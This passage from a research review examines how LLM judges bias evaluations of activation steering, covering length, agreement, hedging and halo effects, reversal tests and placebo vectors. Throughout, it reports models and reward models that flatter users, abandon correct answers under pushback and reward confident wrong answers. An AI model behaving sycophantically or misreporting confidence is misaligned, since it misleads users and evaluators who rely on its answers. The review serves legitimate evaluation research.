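### Judges that dislike length

Newer judges often show little verbosity bias, but this may depend on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found verbosity bias below 0.011 for all of them, about a tenth of the effects in studies from 2023. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, 0.010, yet it chose the elaborated answer every time when Xu and colleagues gave it pairs with equal content. The two studies use different scales, but the contrast is too large for that to be the main explanation. Answers in MT-Bench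 differ in quality, which may decide most verdicts and leave length little influence. *Reliability without Validity* also cautions that its result rests on one set of judging instructions and one definition of length difference.

Some reward models are now biased against length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose version of the correct answer, almost three times as long. They measured how often each model preferred each correct version to the wrong answer. An older model, DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones did worse, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. The developers of those newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length,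 and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the overcorrected models, yet its scores rise with length across a broad collection of answers, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A developer who looked only at that figure would want to penalise length more, which would make the overcorrection worse.

The same Skywork model looks robust in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026). They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and had a language model add a trait to the worse answer and weaken it in the better one. They then measured what share of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. For length, the share ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J-13B, an older model trained specifically for judging. Skywork's share was only 15.5%. But the test always gives the extra length to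 the worse answer, so a judge biased against length has an advantage. A low share can mean that a judge is neutral about length or that it has that bias.

A judge's preference for length also depends on the material it is judging. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred padded answers in *Judging the Judges* but tended to favour the concise answer in EVALUESTEER. A developer who looks up their judge in a published table could therefore still get the sign of b wrong.

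### Agreement with a mistaken user

It is hard to call a preference for agreement a mistake when the question is a matter of opinion. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They kept only the questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added the user's suggestion to each one.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B showed the clearest deference, agreeing with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58% of the time. DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions most often, at 63%, but it agreed with correct ones only 60% of the time, even though it had answered all these questions correctly without help. Many of its original answers were probably lucky guesses, so its agreement with wrong suggestions may reflect confusion as much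 as deference.

A judge should favour agreement when the user is right, which makes its bias toward agreement hard to remove. When Fein and colleagues tried to delete the part of a reward model's activations that tracked agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing useful agreement or making something else worse.

Prompted judges appear much less swayed by agreement in the study by Zhou and colleagues than in the one by Bharadwaj and colleagues. In the first, adding agreement or flattery to the worse answer overturned only 8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, and up to 50% of the weakest judge's. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the three judges that chose agreeable answers 75% to 85% of the time. The results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues used pairs with a real difference in quality, which a moderate preference for agreement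 rarely outweighs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs of roughly equal quality, where the same preference can decide most verdicts.

Evaluations of steering usually compare two similar answers, which come from the same model, address the same question and often give the same advice. A judge that can distinguish clearly better answers from clearly worse ones may therefore still be unsuitable for comparing a steered answer with an unsteered one.

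Even the 8% somewhat overstates the effect, because judges also change their verdicts at random. Across all 12 traits in the study, rewriting changed 384 of Claude's verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct. If the traits had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal, so much of the apparent bias was noise.

### Hedging and emphasis

A judge might favour confident answers because it rewards emphatic words or because it penalises hedges. The difference matters for steering, since a model can sound more confident by dropping "probably" or by adding "undoubtedly".

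*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested both with a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took the 20 emphatic and 20 hedging phrases that language models used most and had GPT-4o work them into existing answers. People then checked that the results read naturally. The larger part of the benchmark had 2,000 answers, and a judge had to decide whether each was correct, given the question and a reference answer.

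Hedging changed many of these verdicts. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 91.2% when they were emphatic and 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% with hedging, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers when they were hedged. Some rejections are defensible. For example, one hedged answer in the benchmark begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict marker might treat as a refusal.

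In the other part, judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. All five judges ranked plain answers above emphatic ones and put hedged ones last. With no added phrases, GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time. This fell to 90.9% when the correct answer was emphatic and 88.3% when it was hedged. When the wrong answer was hedged instead, GPT-4o chose the correct one 96.2% of the time.

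The five-point drop understates the effect of tone, because one answer in each pair was clearly wrong, which left little room for tone to matter. Hedging lowered the log-odds of GPT-4o's preferred answer by about 0.6, which would reduce a hedged answer's chances against an equally good one from 50% to about 35%. For Llama-3-8B, the log-odds fell by between 1.3 and 1.6.

The researchers also compared answers that differed less clearly in quality. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, answers from GPT-4o beat answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding only hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered its win rate to 22.8%, reversing the ranking of the two models.

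Emphatic and hedged wording left people largely unaffected. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 answers against the reference. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for emphatic ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. They only had to check whether an answer matched the reference, and a hedge doesn't change that. The judges had the same reference and task, so when a hedge led them to reject a correct answer, that was usually an error and not a matter of taste. The experiment doesn't show that people are indifferent to confidence when they have no reference answer, or when they are choosing the reply they would rather receive.

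### Confidence in newer judges

Later studies mostly confirm that judges penalize hedging. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored answers from job interviews. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model scored the hedged answers lower. Telling the models to avoid this bias reduced it in some, but left it unchanged or made it worse in others.

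Reward models also favour a confident tone. Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with answers that stated the same thing directly. They argue that a good reward model should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. All five models they tested instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

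Under that ideal ranking, a good judge has no single b for confidence. It should reward a confident tone slightly when the answer is right and penalise it when the answer is wrong. The average b over both kinds of answer could be zero for a judge that does this well and also for one that ignores tone. Tests of confidence therefore need to report results for right and wrong answers separately, as both EMBER and Fein and colleagues do.

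Emphasis has less consistent effects. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores, the same order as in EMBER. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models score the same answer higher when it ends with a higher numerical confidence rating. A reward model may penalise "I am absolutely certain" and reward "confidence: 9 out of 10", so evaluators can't assume that all ways of sounding confident have the same effect.

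Many tests can't separate the effect of emphasis from that of hedging because they change both at once. Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive and the better one less so, which overturned between 6% and 68% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) similarly uses phrases like "It is definitively established that" in wrong answers and "It is possible that" in correct ones. A judge that fails such a test may reward assertive language, penalise hedges, or both. In the houseplant example, steering removes "probably" and adds nothing, so the steered answer would benefit only if the judge penalises hedges.

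There is also some evidence that one judge favours hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model that answers questions about images hedged more on all three benchmarks after it was trained on a language model's ratings. On one benchmark, phrases such as "appears to be" rose from 649 to 1,252 occurrences. The researchers conclude that the model learned the judge's preference for hedging. They inferred that preference from the results of training and did not measure it with counterfactual pairs, so longer answers or some other change could have contributed. But the explanation is plausible, because when a model might describe objects that aren't in the picture, a hedged description is less likely to be false, and a judge could reasonably prefer it.

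### Measuring the judge in use

The sign and size of b depend on the judge, the trait and the kind of answer, so to interpret a win rate, a developer has to measure b for the judge that produced it. The most informative pairs start from the unsteered model's answers to the evaluation questions. The rewrites should change the trait about as much as steering does, because a judge's reaction to an answer almost three times as long may be a poor guide to its reaction to one that is a fifth longer. For length, the developer needs both padded and truncated pairs and should score them separately. For agreement and confidence, at least some of the questions should have known answers.

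The number of pairs matters too. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on a skew near 50% is about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a neutral judge from one with a skew of 58%. With 400 pairs, the margin is about 5 points, barely small enough to detect a b of 0.2, the size of the whole matching effect in the earlier worked example.

The measurement must also use the same prompt and model version as the evaluation. In *Judging the Judges*, a more elaborate prompt moved GPT-4o's padding score from −0.04 to +0.28. That study accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini models through general model names, which the providers can redirect to newer versions at any time. If a developer does the same, the judge's leanings may change between the measurement of b and the scoring of the steered answers.

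## Scoring whether the trait is present, not whether the answer is better

Instead of measuring how much a judge favours a trait, an evaluator can stop asking which answer is better. In most studies of activation vectors, a judge rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, then separately rates its coherence or how well it follows the request, and the researchers combine the scores. In the houseplant example, the answer that opens with a compliment should score as high for coherence as the plain answer. A high trait score is evidence that steering changed the answer as intended, but it can't reveal a matching effect.

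### AxBench's three scales

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced a version of this method that other researchers have since adapted. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts, mostly topics such as "references to rental services". A language model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales:

- *Concept*: how well the answer incorporates the concept.
- *Instruction*: how closely the answer relates to what the user asked.
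- *Fluency*: how natural the text is.

The overall score is the harmonic mean,

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. In one example, the researchers steered a model toward "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and asked it to explain natural selection. The answer began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and described evolution as if it were a well-attended event. It scored 1, 1 and 2, which gives 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.2. Another answer, with weaker steering, scored 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency. An ordinary average would give it 1, but the harmonic mean gives it 0, because the steering had failed.

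Wu and colleagues also tried asking the judge to rate the response on the instruction and the concept together. This didn't work, because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. They give no figures, but the failure is a good reason to keep the scales separate. The fluency scale is meant to prevent a model from scoring well with nonsensical fragments that mention both the concept and the topic.

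The concept judge can detect overt concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When tested on texts that a language model had written with or without a given concept, it gave the higher score to the text with the concept about 93% of the time, counting ties as half. However, a simple classifier based on word counts reached 91%, so the texts evidently contained many giveaway words. The judge may still be poor at subtler distinctions, such as telling a warm answer from a flattering one.

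### When dislike lowers the coherence score

Separate scales remove the direct question of which answer is better, but the judge's likes and dislikes can still affect the quality scale. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, provide some of the clearest evidence. They scored 20 traits from 0 to 100 for expression and for coherence, and averaged the two. For comparison, they also had Gemma 3 27B produce each trait from an instruction alone. No vector had interfered with the model's activations, so there was little reason for its text to break down. Six of the traits scored as follows:

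| Trait requested | Trait score | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 94.6 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Hedging | 93.8 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| Hallucinating | 92.9 | 86.3 | 89.6 |
| Sycophantic | 95.0 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| Self-deprecating | 88.5 | 48.4 | 68.4 |
| Apathetic | 81.8 | 45.5 | 63.7 |

The sycophantic answers showed their trait as strongly as the professional ones, but lost more than 30 points for coherence. The judge's instructions reserve a score of 100 for answers that show a clear understanding of the question and no signs of confusion. An answer like "Repot it or don't, it's only a plant" is rude and unhelpful, but it isn't confused. The low scores therefore probably reflect, at least in part, the judge's bias against these traits. Some of the answers may also have been worse, since a model told to be apathetic might ignore the question and one told to belittle itself might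 ramble. People would have to rate the same answers for clarity to show how much each explanation contributes.

Hedging barely lowered scores, although judges in the EMBER benchmark often rejected correct answers because of hedges. A judge can evidently penalise a trait on one question and not on another. The "hallucinating" answers also scored well, even though the instructions mention hallucinations as a fault. They also tell the judge to ignore correctness, which may explain why it was more lenient toward invented facts than toward a bad attitude.

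This leakage can change which settings a study chooses. Subbiah and colleagues accepted only settings with an average coherence of at least 75. If their judge had been as harsh as Robertson's, even sycophantic answers produced by a plain instruction would have missed that threshold. They would then have had to weaken the vector or report that sycophancy was hard to steer.

*ORBIT* (2026) tries to prevent leakage by telling the judge to ignore style, but it also counts responsiveness to the question as part of coherence, so a curt answer could still lose marks. A better safeguard is to compare the steered answer with an unsteered one that has the same trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does something close to this by setting its coherence floor at 90% of the score of a baseline model instructed to be aligned. For Robertson's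 sycophantic answers, a floor of this kind would be 54 instead of 75. The judge's dislike of the trait then lowers both the steered answer's score and the floor, though the two effects cancel only if steering and instructions produce the trait to a similar degree.

The way researchers combine the trait and coherence scores matters too. With Robertson's average, an unsteered answer that scores 0 for the trait and 100 for coherence gets 50, only 14 points less than the apathetic answers, whereas the harmonic mean would give it 0.

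### When a good impression raises the trait score

A judge that likes an answer overall may also rate it higher on every separate scale, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for an overall verdict and for verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores. The judges may have based their overall verdicts on style, or their style scores on their overall impression. Either way, the style score is not much use as a separate measurement.

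*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly with 18 kinds of alteration, each aimed at a particular aspect of a text, and found that language models confused the criteria. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), judges tended to give similar scores on all dimensions even when an answer was weaker on some. The problem was smaller in role-playing tasks, where the judge assessed each dimension independently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) scores each criterion in a separate call for this reason, as do most recent steering studies. Separate calls prevent one score from directly influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole answer each time and may form the same impression.

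Language models may be no more prone to halo effects than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 models that marked essays. A first comparison suggested that the models' halo effects were at least as large as those of trained human markers, but a comparison using the same marking scheme showed no credible excess. The paper leaves the question open.

Scoring instructions sometimes mix trait and quality. AxBench instructs its concept judge to disregard grammar and coherence, but reserves the top score for "stronger and more natural integration" of the concept. A clumsy compliment would score 1 and a graceful one 2, although both flatter the user. A better scale for flattery would measure how much praise the answer contains, regardless of quality.

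A trait-scoring judge can also fail to detect the trait. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a claim's scope, meaning how many situations it covers, from its strength, meaning how firmly it commits to them. In the houseplant answer, changing "often" to "always" widens the scope, and changing "probably" to "certainly" increases the strength. The paper's seven judges detected increases in scope but largely missed increases in strength. A judge scoring confident tone could therefore underrate steering that only removes "probably". Asking a judge the opposite question, such as how tentative the answer is, can expose some of these errors.

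### Thirty-six vectors and one judge

The July 2026 study by Subbiah and colleagues at Columbia University shows how much can depend on a single judge. They made vectors for 36 writing traits in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. None of the traits was flattery or overall length. The closest were assertive language, short punchy sentences, long flowing sentences and sharp criticism. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge at three stages:

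- *Choosing the examples.* Each model wrote 5,000 responses per trait, some with instructions to show the trait and some with instructions to avoid it. The researchers kept the first kind if GPT-4.1-mini scored them above 50 for the trait and the second kind if it scored them below 50.
- *Tuning the strength.* The researchers tried two layers and five strengths, with five questions for each setting. They took the best setting that met the coherence floor, then searched nearby strengths in steps of 0.1.
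- *Scoring the result.* GPT-4.1-mini scored the tuned vectors on the same kind of question. The researchers present these scores as the best case.

Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and informal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Tweet style, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure and conditional expressions were among the ten least effective in both. Emoji worked well only in Qwen and onomatopoeia only in Llama. Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often failed to show the trait.

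When the vectors were then applied to writing summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and headers carried over poorly in both models, but tweet style became considerably stronger.

The judge changed along with the tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from the tasks. GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails, on a scale from −2 to 2 instead of 0 to 100. If GPT-4o was simply stricter, traits would seem to weaken even when the writing had not changed. Strictness alone can't explain why tweet style improved while other traits declined, so the tasks, or differences in how the two judges score particular traits, must also have mattered. Having GPT-4o score the original answers too would have largely separated the effect of the judge from the effect of the tasks.

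The judge had also been tested very little on these traits. *Persona vectors* compared its scores with human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, none of which is among the 36. This lack of testing may not matter for bullet points, but it does for assertiveness. Human checks can also be too easy. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people compared pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs is little evidence that the judge can tell a 50 from a 60, and tuning relies on differences of that kind.

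### Selecting and testing with the same judge

When a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, partly because of luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good and the judge's average for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-looking setting will then appear about 8 points better than it is. Subbiah and colleagues began with ten settings and only five questions for each, so errors of this size are plausible.

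Scoring a steering strength on instructions that weren't used to select it removes the effect of lucky scores during selection. Wu and colleagues used half of their instructions to select a strength for each concept and the other half to score it. But the same judge scored both halves, so its consistent errors remained.

Suppose a developer steers toward warmth. At strength 2 the true warmth is 70, and the judge scores it correctly. At strength 3 the true warmth falls to 60, but the judge gives the answers 75 because they contain more exclamation marks, which inflate its warmth scores. The developer picks strength 3. On new questions the judge gives 75 again, which seems to confirm the choice. Filtering examples with the same judge makes this worse, because the vector itself may then point toward exclamation marks.

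A second judge can catch such an error if it doesn't make the same one. In *ORBIT*, GPT-4o-mini calibrated the steering strength and scored the results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rescored one set of answers. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.78 for the traits and 0.86 for coherence. The judges ranked the methods in the same order for steering two or three traits at once, but ranked the top two in opposite order for a single trait.

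Robertson and colleagues had three judges score the same 88,000 responses. Average trait scores ranged from 40 to 59 depending on the judge, so a fixed threshold such as 50 would mean something different for each. The three judges' scores gave the same best setting for only 9 of the 20 traits. But the judges largely agreed on how well each trait could be steered, and *PERSONA* (2026) also reports high agreement between judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Changing the judge therefore seems unlikely to overturn a large effect, but it could well reverse a small difference between two methods. Agreement between judges also doesn't rule out a bias they all share.

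### Counting words, hedges and praise

A program can score many traits without a judge. The 36 traits in the Columbia study include bullet points, emoji, semicolons, ampersands and words in capitals, all of which a program can count, but the researchers used judges for every trait. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) used a judge with adapted AxBench instructions and also checked directly for the target term when the concept was verifiable, such as a temperature.

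Length is the easiest of the three traits to measure. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) used word counts, along with formulas for reading difficulty, formality and variety of vocabulary, to test how well models rewrote texts on request. A small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the word count 84% of the time about which text was longer, and with the formulas for reading difficulty and formality 73% of the time. The prompt asked the judge which text was "more verbose", which isn't quite the same as longer. Still, there is little reason to use a judge for length when counting words is so easy.

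Chang and colleagues also used the formulas to measure side effects. They treated each text as a point in a space with one dimension per property, and split the movement from the original to the rewrite into a part in the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. The side-effect score was the second part divided by the total movement, so a perfect rewrite would score 0. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.72, which means that requests to change some properties usually changed others a good deal. A study that steers toward length could use the same method to check whether its answers also became more formal.

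However, a word count can't distinguish between useful detail, padding, and a sentence that the model repeats until it runs out of space. It also fails if the study cuts answers short. Wu and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Robertson and colleagues to 256. With limits that low, steering that doubled the length of an answer might appear to have no effect.

To score confidence, a program can count hedges from a list, such as the 20 phrases in EMBER. The original houseplant answer has 18 words and two hedges, "probably" and "often", and the confident version has no hedges. If steering toward length added 72 words and no hedges, the rate would fall from 11 to about 2 per 100 words even though both hedges remained, so a study should report both the number and the rate. The count also doesn't show whether a hedge was justified. It falls by one whether steering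 removes "probably", which changes the tone, or "often", which can make a true statement false.

Praise is harder to count. A list of phrases such as "great question" will miss "most people wouldn't have noticed that", and a search for "great" will count "a great pot" as praise for the user. These errors matter less if they are equally common in steered and unsteered answers, but steering may change the style of praise as well as the amount. A developer should therefore read a sample of both sets of answers.

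Other measures of text quality don't need a judge. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* calculates how improbable each steered answer is for the unsteered model with aligned instructions. This can detect broken text, but it would also penalise clear text in an unusual style, and it can miss repetition, which language models predict easily.

### Changes of position under pushback

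A developer can measure agreement by having a user object to the model's answer and counting how often the model changes its position. A program can do the counting if the model ends each reply with its verdict in a fixed format. Many benchmarks report only the share of answers that change, but *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can be misleading.

One study replayed conversations with 11 recent models about 760,000 times. Each replay contained a question, an answer, an objection and a request to answer again. A matched control left out the objection, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without an objection. To test steering, a developer needs this control for both the steered and the unsteered model. For example, if the steered model changes 40% of its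 answers with an objection and 15% without, and the unsteered model changes 20% and 5%, steering has increased the effect of the objection from 15 to 25 percentage points.

How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on how the user words the objection. When a user said the opposite verdict was right on a moral question, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control. A mild challenge that named no alternative added only 5 points. Across ten models, how the models ranked on stated opinions had almost no correlation with how they ranked on challenges. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), existing sycophancy benchmarks each fix the wording and the number of turns without testing those choices.

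A change of position may also be an improvement. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when the user offers no new information from correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, pushback led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to redo its calculations and correct itself, so it abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Evaluators can detect this difference only by using questions with known answers.

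Even when a model abandons a right answer, it may not be deferring to the user. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a wrong answer in the prompt changed models' answers 91.6% of the time when it had no speaker, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. Huang and Zhang found that the effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers were divided than on those it always answered the same way. Steering that only made a model less certain could therefore look like steering toward agreement. Running the same test after steering the opposite way would help distinguish the two.

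A pushback test also misses flattery that leaves the model's position unchanged. A model could praise the user's sharp eye and still insist, when the user objects, that the houseplant needs a bigger pot. It would do well on the test even if a developer had successfully steered it toward flattery.

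## Steering in both directions and against a placebo

In a *reversal test*, the developer steers the model toward a trait and then toward its opposite, with the same method and strength. Reporting both results makes each easier to interpret. If a preference judge favours length, it should prefer longer answers about houseplants to unsteered ones, and unsteered ones to shorter ones. Real results are rarely that symmetrical. The asymmetry can come from the judge, from the model being harder to steer in one direction, or from damage that steering does to the text. The developer needs a separate measure of the trait to tell which.

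### Reading both results together

The table gives invented results for a reversal test on length, in which the unsteered answers average 100 words and the judge has no information about the user.

| Steering toward length | Steering toward brevity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 words, wins 69% | Removes 50 words, wins 31% | The judge favours length |
| Adds 10 words, wins 54% | Removes 50 words, wins 31% | The judge favours length, but the model hardly gets longer |
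| Adds 50 words, wins 54% | Removes 50 words, wins 31% | The judge dislikes short answers but cares little about extra length, or steering damaged the text |
| Adds 50 words, wins 42% | Removes 50 words, wins 42% | Steering damaged the text, or the judge likes the original length best |
| Adds 5 words, wins 50% | Removes 5 words, wins 50% | Steering barely worked, so the test says little about the judge |

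Two of these cases have the same win rates, 54% and 31%, and only the word counts distinguish them. If steering added just 10 words, the judge's preference for length is about 0.016 in log-odds per word in both directions, and the asymmetry comes from the model. If steering added 50 words, the model changed length equally in both directions, and the asymmetry has another cause. The judge could penalise brevity without rewarding length, or it could have a steady preference for length (b = 0.48) combined with a side effect of q = −0.32, which gives the same win rates. The reversal test can't distinguish these two explanations, but a placebo can help.

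The test also cannot separate the judge's liking for the trait from the matching effect. Separating them requires users with opposite wishes, as in the four-cell comparison described earlier.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measured the trait separately from the outcome. The study steered a model toward and away from traits in simple economic games, including one in which a player decides how much money to share. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response expressed the trait and separately extracted the decision, such as the amount shared. The same model did both jobs, but its preferences have little room to affect how it reads a dollar amount.

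Steering at equal strength in both directions may not change the trait by equal amounts, so it is worth running a second comparison in which the developer adjusts the strengths until the changes match. The stronger steering may do more damage, so this comparison should supplement the equal-strength one.

### Little room to add a favoured trait

A trait that a model already shows strongly has more room to fall than to rise. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, proposed *steerability indices* that take the starting point into account. They told models to follow principles that expressed a trait or its opposite, then asked whether the models would say various other statements. The answers gave an estimated distribution for how likely a model was to show the trait. They compared this with two extremes, one in which every answer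 shows the trait and one in which none does. The index for steering toward the trait is

index = (W(unsteered, all) − W(steered, all)) / W(all, none)

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For steering away from the trait, "none" replaces "all" in the numerator. A negative index means the model moved the wrong way.

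For example, say the extremes are 0 and 1 and the unsteered model averages 0.8. Steering toward the trait raises the average to 0.9, so the index is (0.2 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.1. Steering away lowers it to 0.4, so the index is (0.8 − 0.4) / 1 = 0.4. Steering away looks four times as effective, even though the model moved half of the available distance in both directions.

The paper describes the indices as relative to the room available in each direction, but the formula divides by the full distance between the extremes. The index is therefore a good measure of how much behaviour changed, but not of resistance. Developers should measure resistance by dividing each movement by the room in that direction, which gives 50% both ways in the example. This ratio becomes unreliable when there is almost no room, because a tiny random change can then be a large share of it.

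All six models moved further, on average, when steered away from a trait than toward it. With a single principle in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's average index was 0.22 toward the traits and 0.56 away from them. Miehling and colleagues attribute the limits on steering both to skewed starting points and to resistance that differs by direction. The averages alone don't establish that resistance differs, because if Llama's unsteered average were about 0.72, both figures would be roughly 78% of the room available in their direction.

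### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* maps which traits have room to increase. The study made activation vectors for 53 traits, from empathy to sarcasm, and applied them to two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Besides the *natural* traits described earlier, which score at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gain little from it, the study identified two other groups:

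- *Steerable*: the unsteered model scores below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- *Intractable*: the unsteered model scores below 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, or the model won't produce the examples needed to make a vector.

Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one. Being long-winded was among the natural traits, so a reversal test on this model would probably show a small effect of steering toward length and a large effect of steering toward brevity, even if the judge's score rose by the same amount with each extra word. Sycophancy, one of the traits that steering raised most, has much more room to rise.

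There is some evidence that people tend to approve of natural traits. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked seven of the 17 traits for clinical conversations as desirable, and those seven included all six traits that were natural in both models. This is one expert's opinion about one setting, but it fits the general worry that if training instils the traits evaluators like, the traits a judge is most likely to favour will often have the least room to increase.

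The three labels are crude. The natural group has no lower limit on the change, so it includes humour in gpt-oss-20b, even though adding the humour vector lowered the humour score by 27 points. That looks more like a failed vector than a trait with no room to increase. The intractable label can also mislead, because a model that can't be used to make a vector can sometimes still be steered. The study couldn't make an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, but a vector from a less restrained version of the same model raised the original model's evil score to about 62.

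According to its limitations section, the study added vectors only in the positive direction and used no random vectors for comparison. A developer can use its map to see where a reversal test is likely to be lopsided, but the study didn't run one. The scores for gpt-oss-20b also came from the model itself, so an independent judge might sort some of its traits differently.

### Lopsided steering from a neutral start

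Steering can also be asymmetric when a model has room to move in both directions. In the moral-choice experiments by Blandfort and colleagues, opposite cues often had unequal effects on models with no detectable initial preference. No judge scored these choices, so the asymmetry had to come from the models.

They measured steerability toward an option as the log-odds of choosing it with a cue minus the log-odds without one. The asymmetry is the difference between the two steerabilities. In their worked example, a model must choose whether to save young or old people:

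| | Chooses young | Chooses old |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% | 40% |
| Cue favouring the young | 80% | 20% |
| Cue favouring the old | 55% | 45% |

steerability toward young = ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98

steerability toward old = ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.20

asymmetry = 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78

The negative sign means that the model was easier to push toward saving the young.

Among these neutral cases, the asymmetry was statistically significant in 44.4% of choices about whom to save and 39.3% of questions about social stereotypes. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered these figures to 43.0% and 28.6%. The share was only 8.8% for everyday dilemmas, where the cues named a value such as honesty instead of one of the options. In one of the starkest results, Grok 4.1 Fast showed no detectable preference between saving men and women, and telling it that it was male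 changed nothing, but when told that it was female, it chose to save the women 99% of the time.

The strength of a model's initial preference explained only about 16% of the variation in how much easier the model was to steer in one direction than the other. On the stereotype questions, models with strong initial preferences tended to be easier to steer away from them, but on the choices about whom to save, such models tended to be easier to steer further toward them. Measuring the unsteered model therefore can't replace steering it in both directions.

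Opposite cues can even push a model in the same direction. Without any cue, GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off chose to save old people 42% of the time. This fell to 11% when the user expressed a preference for saving the young, but it also fell to 26% when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. About half of the 31-point drop therefore occurred whichever group the user named. This was the most lopsided result for age in that model, so it isn't typical, but a study that tested only the preference for the young would have counted the whole drop as successful steering.

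The 44% figure shouldn't be applied to length, flattery or confidence. A model may resist a cue about whom to save because following it seems discriminatory, but a request for longer answers doesn't raise that objection.

### Random vectors as placebos

The placebo for activation steering is a random vector of the same size as the steering vector. If random vectors of that size also change the score, the result isn't specific to the target trait.

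In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) studied how to reduce sycophancy by steering. The user stated a philosophical opinion, and the model chose between two answers, one of which agreed with the user. The researchers measured the log-odds of the agreeing answer. They steered with a vector made specifically for sycophancy and with ready-made vectors for the critical roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. As a control, they also steered with ten random vectors at the same strength.

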